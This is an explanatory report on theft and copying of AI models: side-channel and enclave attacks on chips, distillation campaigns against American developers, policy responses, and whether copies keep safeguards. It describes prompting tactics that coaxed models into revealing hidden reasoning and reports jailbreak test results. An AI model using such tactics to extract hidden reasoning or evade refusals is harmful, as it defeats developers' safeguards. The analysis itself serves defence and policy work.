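Even if a device's software keeps its owner from reading the memory, the owner can still measure the chip while it runs. Chips store numbers as ones and zeros, and a chip's power draw and radio emissions vary slightly with how many bits are ones, or how many change from one step to the next.

Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight, which is either 3 or 5, and its signal gets stronger with the number of ones in the binary result. The attacker enters 3 and then 5. If the weight is 3, the results are 9 and 15, or 1001 and 1111 in binary, and the signal gets stronger. If the weight is 5, the results are 15 and 25, or 1111 and 11001, and the signal gets weaker. On a real chip, many other operations run at the same time and hide the difference, so the attacker takes a very large number of measurements with different inputs and chooses the weight whose predicted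 signals fit them best.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used this principle to read weights from two small Nvidia computers of the kind that runs neural networks in cameras and drones. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and could open the device, place a probe near the chip and practise on an identical device. They tested the attack on a standard image-recognition network with millions of randomly set weights. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano after ten days of measurements, and 316 from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano after one day. In the Orin Nano's later layers, each measurable step mixes four weights, so the attacker may have to consider 4 billion combinations instead of the 256 possible values of a single weight.

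Working out each weight from recordings of the Jetson Nano took about six minutes. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues considered a full extraction beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and recommended preventing physical access, but a camera maker can't do that after selling the camera.

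Other attacks recover only a model's architecture. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running small models inside devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and held a probe over the part of the chip with the strongest signal. They identified one layer at a time by comparing its signal with those of up to 5,530 possible configurations. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest of their 18 test models, with 242 layers, would take about a month. On average, they got 99.91 per cent of the details right. In one of the few errors, they read a layer of 965 units as 963.

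NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, describes this as recreating a stolen model with 99.91 per cent accuracy. That is misleading, because the attack recovered no weights. A copier with only the architecture would still have to train the model or get the weights some other way. Side channels can reveal even less. In an experiment that *JUDGESTEALER* summarises, Nazari and colleagues used a small device's memory consumption to identify which family of language models it was running.

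### Secure enclaves and confidential computing

Chip makers offer hardware that is meant to keep weights secret even from whoever controls the device. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area of the processor and memory that the rest of the device, including its operating system, can't read. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running language models inside the enclave of Arm processors, the type in most phones. This is difficult partly because language models are large. The paper's test model, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, takes up about 8 gigabytes. Enclaves also can't easily use a phone's graphics processor. In Sun and colleagues' study, 54 per cent of the apps with models relied on the graphics processor for speed.

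Confidential computing applies the same idea to servers. Intel and AMD processors encrypt a protected program's memory with keys that the server's operating system never has, and Nvidia extends the protection to its AI chips. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running and whether the protection is on. A developer can check the attestation before sending the key that decrypts its weights, so it can run a model on someone else's computers without trusting their owner. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential computing protects the weights on the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the connections between chips.

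Researchers disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt the memory that holds a model's weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the older H100 doesn't encrypt this memory but Blackwell does. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in Blackwell's memory too, and that the chip only controls which programs may read them, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow.

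In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same location as the same coded text, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier, but they worked on an older type of memory.

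Some of the keys were attestation signing keys from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can forge a statement that a server is protected. The researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's confidential computing. A developer who believed the forged statement could send the key that decrypts its weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker needs only a short key, so even a frontier model's size does not protect it.

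SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Both companies exclude physical attacks on the memory connection from the protection they promise, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum. The lack of a fix matters most when a developer installs its model on a customer's own servers, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common in finance, healthcare and government. The customer can then open the server at leisure, whereas an outsider would first have to get into the building.

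### Language models in phones and browsers

Developers now also put language models on ordinary people's devices. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported in May that Google's Chrome browser downloads a file of several gigabytes to desktop computers by default. The file contains Gemini Nano, a small language model. The software that runs such models can reach hundreds of millions of devices, according to Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*.

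At least one copy of Gemini Nano has been public for some time. On the Hugging Face page *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, an outsider posted the model's weights from a June 2024 test version of Chrome, converted to another format without Google's endorsement. Chrome checks for a new version of the model whenever it starts, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, but Google can't update copies downloaded from elsewhere.

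The leak probably adds little danger. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma 4 models, including two versions for phones, so someone who wants to misuse a small language model doesn't need Gemini Nano.

### Shipping the weights as a choice

A developer who ships a model to millions of devices knows that every owner will have the weights, and researchers showed years ago how little encryption protects them. If someone extracts the model and misuses it, the developer can hardly argue that the extraction was unforeseeable. A developer who offers the model only through an API has not taken this risk, and also avoids physical attacks that Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, consider infeasible in data centres.

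Shipping a model on phones can still be reasonable, because it works without an internet connection and lets people keep their photos and messages to themselves. If the model can do little harm, these benefits may well justify the risk that someone copies it. But because the developer can't recall the weights, taking reasonable care mostly means deciding which models to ship.

Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted by 9to5Mac, pointed out that Apple had designed its system so that the hash function didn't need to stay secret. A developer could apply the same standard when deciding whether to ship a language model, and ship the model only if they would also be willing to publish its weights. Encrypting the weights would still be worthwhile because it stops casual copiers with little effort, but a developer shouldn't rely on encryption to make a dangerous model safe to ship.

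When a supplier such as SenseTime licenses a model to app companies and lets them install it on phones, it accepts the risk that someone will copy the model from a phone, even though it never deals with the phones' owners. An app company that leaves the model file unencrypted makes a separate mistake, and may deserve more of the blame for an easy theft than the supplier that trained the model.

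## The distillation campaigns against American AI companies

Even when a developer keeps its model's weights private, others can train a model on the answers it sends customers. During 2026, three American developers and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on a very large scale. Several of those companies publish their own models' weights, so capabilities copied from an American model can end up in a model that anyone can download.

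### The accusations

Suspicions of distillation go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to compete with OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

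In a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies' services. At about the same time, Google complained that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, as The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported. Google did not publicly name the company behind the campaign.

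Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
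| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers. Anthropic then released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to the new model.

By September, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The largest was by Alibaba, which had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, about nine times as many as the three companies in the February disclosure combined. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train several versions of its Qwen model.

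The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Some of the details in the agencies' warning are inconsistent. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, though the dates would still be wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights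 OpenAI had published under a licence that permits nearly any use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the warning for exactly who copied what, but they don't mean that the campaigns didn't happen.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a further campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The copiers wanted the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer, which OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated the models into repeating this reasoning in readable form, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed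 a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected.

### How answers become training data

The simplest method is to treat the teacher's answers as example solutions. The copier trains the student to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number, called the loss:

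$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is about 3.0. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33. After training on enough answers, the student writes much as the teacher would, even in reply to new prompts. The copier needs only the text of the teacher's answers.

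The answer to a hard problem doesn't show the student how to solve it, so copiers also want the teacher's written reasoning, which developers often hide. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude an answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it down step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude would have used, but a student can still learn a method from it.

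Copiers can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, so that the student learns without imitating the teacher's text. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem several times, and training makes its better attempts more likely. This requires a way to judge the attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, points out that checking that 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't take a capable model, but checking that someone has correctly translated a large program into another programming language does. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. If a student writes four solutions and Claude gives them 2, 9, 4 and 7 points out of 10, training can use those grades as the reward signal, making the second and fourth solutions more likely and the others less likely.

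A company can copy a model without having an account with its developer. Anthropic says some companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, who had often saved them without the users' knowledge. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The conversations that Chinese companies fed into Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Those people are victims of the copying itself, however the resulting model is later used.

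### Why a campaign is hard to see

In Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it received, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any office worker might send that prompt. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

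Individual accounts can be quite inactive. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 700 exchanges per account, and users averaged four prompts each during the two busy days that OpenAI described.

Most copiers reach American models through resellers known as transfer stations, which also serve ordinary Chinese customers who want help with tasks like translation or coding. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another. CNAS found that the most popular reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made over 50,000 sales, and that one transfer station listed the cost of bans as a normal business expense.

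Copiers can also split their requests between companies, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give customers access to many companies' models through one API, can hide who the customer is.

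It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for answering any one of these prompts. But it is fair to expect developers to look for patterns across accounts, especially since February 2026, when the whole industry learned from the disclosures what to look for.

### What the attributions rest on

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure the accounts shared and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

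This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders cannot verify most of what Anthropic reports. Shared infrastructure is weak evidence by itself, because different copiers use the same resellers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company, in accounts it had linked to Alibaba. For the July campaign, OpenAI published no technical evidence against Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

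Some evidence also comes from Chinese sources. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other Chinese documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This evidence makes the general accusation quite credible, though it can't confirm Anthropic's count for any one company.

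DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Their denial concerns R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

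### Defences and what they cost honest customers

Developers mostly start by looking for suspicious traffic. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who score its models' answers, try to extract their reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. However, a university team might do all of these things for research. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for teachers and students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers often posed as them. Honest applicants from these groups now have to prove more to get access.

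Detecting a copier doesn't necessarily stop it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. OpenAI took almost four weeks to shut down the July campaign after first noticing it, although there was little activity for most of that time.

Protecting the model's reasoning seems to have worked better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), dated 12 October, estimates that new methods cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the result for reasoning as "10 to 100 times lower", which is the same range. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), one new measure restricts customers from changing the earlier part of a conversation,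 and another separates Anthropic's older models from its newer ones.

These figures are early and come from Anthropic, which built the defences and can't count copying that it fails to notice. Some outside evidence supports them. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans said in late November that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

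This protection also restricts honest customers. A doctor or accountant who wants to check how a model reached its conclusion can't read the reasoning. A programmer who wants to edit a conversation, for example to remove a mistake before the model builds on it, may no longer be able to.

The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful as training data. Anthropic said in February that it was developing countermeasures with this aim and that they should not affect legitimate customers. Sparing those customers will be difficult if the detectors make mistakes. A customer whose account Anthropic closes by mistake knows about it and can complain, but one who receives slightly worse answers may never find out, and might put faulty code into a product. The agencies warn that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.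 Ordinary customers have no such checks, so altered answers could fool them more often than they fool copiers.

Sharing information should help companies deal with campaigns that no single company can fully see. OpenAI shared what it learned in July with the Frontier Model Forum and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. CNAS thinks the Forum could do more, since xAI, the developer of Grok, was not a member as of June 2026. CNAS also reports that companies hesitate to share information because competition law limits cooperation between rivals and the Stored Communications Act limits what they may disclose about their customers.

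CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, so that two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. Website operators already use this method against terrorist videos. Sharing hashes would protect customers' privacy fairly well. But if companies also exchange lists of suspicious accounts, one company's mistake could shut an honest customer out of several services.

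### How much of the Chinese companies' progress distillation explains

The American agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. If the agencies are right, American developers unintentionally contribute a great deal to what Chinese models can do. The evidence that distillation is this important is weaker than the evidence that the campaigns took place.

Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, put all the example solutions used to train DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. From these estimates, CNAS concludes that even a third of the copied text would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude".

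That overstates the gap, which would be about 8 to 21 times. The three companies also took unequal shares. DeepSeek had under 1 per cent of the exchanges, or between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens by Lambert's method. That is less than the 6.4 billion R1 used, but would still be a sizeable addition. The comparison is much more impressive for MiniMax, which had about four-fifths of the exchanges.

The number of tokens can't show how much a student model improved. CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the companies has the data to do this. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because programming is easier to distil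 or because Chinese companies put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

CNAS also argues that competitive companies wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it didn't help. This is a good reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show how much, since a company would also use a method that saved it only a few months. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

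The news from November is mixed on how much these companies depend on distillation. Z.AI's delay suggests that distillation matters to its largest model, which has about 3 trillion weights. In the same week, however, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Moonshot worried most about computing power, and expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to chips overseas. Distillation probably gives these companies a substantial head start on particular skills, but they still need much engineering and computing power of their own.

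### Whether the accusers can complain

The companies that make these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and they want certain policies from the government. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In its February disclosure, it argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress was not evidence against those limits, because much of the progress came from American models, and that distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic therefore has an interest in making distillation look important. This is a reason to have its figures checked independently, though not a reason to think it invented them.

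Critics often object that American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Elon Musk responded to the February disclosure by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past deliberate restrictions, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

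This reply supports complaints about false identities and stolen payment details, but it does less to show that learning from a model's answers is wrong in itself. A developer that believes it may learn from any text it can lawfully read would need another reason why a rival may not learn from text the rival has lawfully bought. The strongest reason is probably safety, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But that objection concerns what the copier releases, and it would apply equally to a dangerous model trained without distillation.

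OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is calmer about this than many in Washington. He told reporters that the public may reasonably care about national competitiveness, but that solving the problem is "a technical question". Anthropic's October results give this view some support. Just Security argues instead that technical defences can't be enough, because a copier who fails loses only some accounts and can try again the next day. Both may be partly right. Better defences make each useful answer harder to get, which discourages copying even if nobody punishes it, but they have to keep working against well-funded companies that look for new weaknesses in every model.

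### What a copier owes the developer

Developers' terms of use usually forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, so a copier who has agreed to the terms breaks a contract. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that courts may refuse to enforce such terms. A licence normally permits the use of something the licensor owns, but in their view copyright covers neither a model's weights nor most of its answers, so there may be nothing to license. A court may also decide that federal copyright law overrides a contract that gives a developer copyright-like control over material the law leaves free.

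Lemley and Henderson expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses. They observe that developers had closed accounts for violating their terms but had never sued for damages or a court order. They don't regret the lack of lawsuits, because such terms can discourage honest research and protect large companies from competitors. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, so a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the developer's terms.

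Copyright gives developers little help. American law protects only works by human authors, and a model's answer usually has no human author. If a customer has contributed enough to count as the author, the rights would normally belong to the customer. A copier who uses the model to grade answers takes even less that copyright could protect, since a score of 7 out of 10 isn't a creative work.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It is hard to call an answer secret if the developer sells it to anyone. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because OpenAI and Anthropic try to conceal it. American law lets people work out a rival's secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but not by misrepresentation, so the false accounts would count against the copier. Just Security still considers it an open question whether answers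 systematically extracted from a model qualify as trade secrets.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better. It prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and according to Just Security, using fraudulent credentials to get past restrictions could qualify. The Supreme Court narrowed a related part of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. It would therefore be hard to prosecute a customer who signs up honestly and then trains a student model, and much easier to prosecute someone who uses a stolen API key. CNAS adds that using fraudulent accounts may also amount to wire fraud.

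Winning a judgment against a company in China would be difficult. Microsoft sued the operators of one transfer station in December 2024 for reselling stolen access to OpenAI's models. People had used that access to make fake sexual images. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. American prosecutors could charge people in China but would have little chance of bringing them to trial.

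All of these claims concern what the copier did to the developer. If someone used a distilled model to attack a hospital, the hospital couldn't recover its losses by showing that the copier had broken OpenAI's terms of use. It would need its own claim against the attacker, the copier or the developer.

### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026, the White House published NSTM-4, a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In the memorandum, the administration promised to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum did not make distillation a crime, which would take an act of Congress.

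The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter foreign copiers. CNAS has also proposed a gentler measure, asking the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop advice for smaller developers, which may be targets but can't afford large security teams. A bill from October 2026 also covers NIST guidance.

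Trump administration officials have threatened sanctions. One option is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. According to Zhou, the government had not put any company on the list for distillation as of mid-October. Z.AI had been on it since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

The Entity List might not stop distillation. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as subject to export controls, so an American developer could perhaps still lawfully answer a listed company's prompts. CNAS and Just Security therefore want the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow the government to ban such services and then freeze the assets of companies that kept copying. Just Security admits that China could retaliate by restricting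 exports of rare earths, which American industry can't easily replace.

The government has since put pressure on Chinese AI companies by restricting their access to chips instead. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything. A person quoted by The Business Times said it could push the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

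## What a distilled copy inherits: abilities and safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude and warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American developers add. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

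Together, these statements suggest that American developers are an unwilling source of dangerous models. This is true only if a distilled copy acquires the original's dangerous abilities and loses its safeguards, and if the people who misuse it had no other way to do the same harm.

### Early students mostly learned style

The first careful test of what students learn was discouraging for copiers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used open models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights as students. They trained them on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal or better.

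Tests with right and wrong answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the original model did so 13 per cent of the time and the student 81 per cent. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning method was confident, well organised and completely wrong.

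Copying a narrow skill worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same model on them, its score rose to 27. They concluded that a language model gets most of its ability from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that training on a modest number of answers mainly teaches it to use abilities it already has. If so, a copier with a stronger starting model should gain more from the same answers.

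### What changed with reasoning data

By January 2025, developers had much stronger models to start from, and teachers that wrote out long solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained six students on 800,000 examples from its own model, R1. The students learned only from these examples, without reinforcement learning of their own. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming-contest problems (LiveCodeBench).

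| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student from Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student from Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
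| Student from Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, one that learned from R1's solutions and one that practised on problems by itself. The distilled version scored about 26 points higher in mathematics, 17 in programming and 7 in science. The science test probably depends most on stored knowledge, so the smaller gain there fits what Gudibande and colleagues had found.

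In mathematics, DeepSeek's smallest student outperformed the best closed models that don't reason at length before answering, a result the DeepSeek team called remarkable. The advantage was limited to mathematics, and GPT-4o was far ahead of that student in science and programming.

Small differences in the mathematics column mean little, because the exam has only 30 problems. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one R1 student on the same exam scored between 60 and 80 per cent. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, so its figures are steadier than a single run, but they can't show that the 32-billion-parameter student is better than the 70-billion one. This variation is too small to explain the gap between distillation and practice alone.

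Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges with Claude would be about four times as many examples as the models distilled from R1 were trained on. But DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning, whereas outsiders have to get American models to reveal their reasoning or do without it.

Some skills can be copied with far fewer answers. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun and colleagues copied the ability to judge other models' answers, using budgets of roughly 300 and 2,000 queries. Their teachers included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Students agreed with their teachers at most 87 per cent of the time when choosing the better of two answers, and at most 73 per cent of the time when scoring a single answer. A copier could then use the student to grade another model during training, without sending further suspicious requests to the developer.

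### How capable the alleged copies are

The experiments with R1 and ChatGPT show that distillation can transfer useful abilities. Governments have tested the Chinese models directly for dangerous abilities, especially hacking. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had looked equal to models only two months old. V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. A distilled model might well show this pattern, doing best where its maker had collected the most examples, but so might any model trained with well-known tests in mind.

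Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, was also well behind. The American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never gained the most serious kind of control, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

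The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is a reasonable guess, since a model that only imitates another will rarely surpass it and may fail where it has no examples to follow. But Moonshot then closed much of the gap. In December, the British institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so Moonshot may have had few of its answers to learn from.

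K3.1 Pro is clearly capable of dangerous work, but we can't infer from this where it got the ability. Moonshot may have distilled general programming skills from Claude and then used reinforcement learning to improve them. Finding and exploiting software flaws draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so a copier can end up with a model that is good at hacking without collecting answers about it.

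### Refusals can pass to a student, but filters cannot

A stolen weight file contains the model's trained refusals but not the provider's filters and account checks. A distiller gets none of these directly, but the student model can learn to refuse by imitating refusals in the teacher's answers. Training on those answers can't reproduce a separate filtering program or a team that watches for abuse.

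Gudibande and colleagues found that refusals transfer. As they trained student models on more of ChatGPT's conversations, the models wrote less toxic text and learned to decline requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. This is direct evidence against the idea that distillation by itself removes safeguards, because the researchers compared the same models before and after training. But their data covered many kinds of conversations. A company that asks Claude only for programming help and data analysis will receive few refusals, so its student model will have few examples of caution to imitate.

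*DeepSeek-R1* shows how much difference a filter can make. DeepSeek's service compares each prompt with a list of sensitive terms and has another model review any conversation that matches. People who download R1 don't get this filter and would have to build their own. DeepSeek's researchers asked several models 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects, then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were unsafe.

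| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
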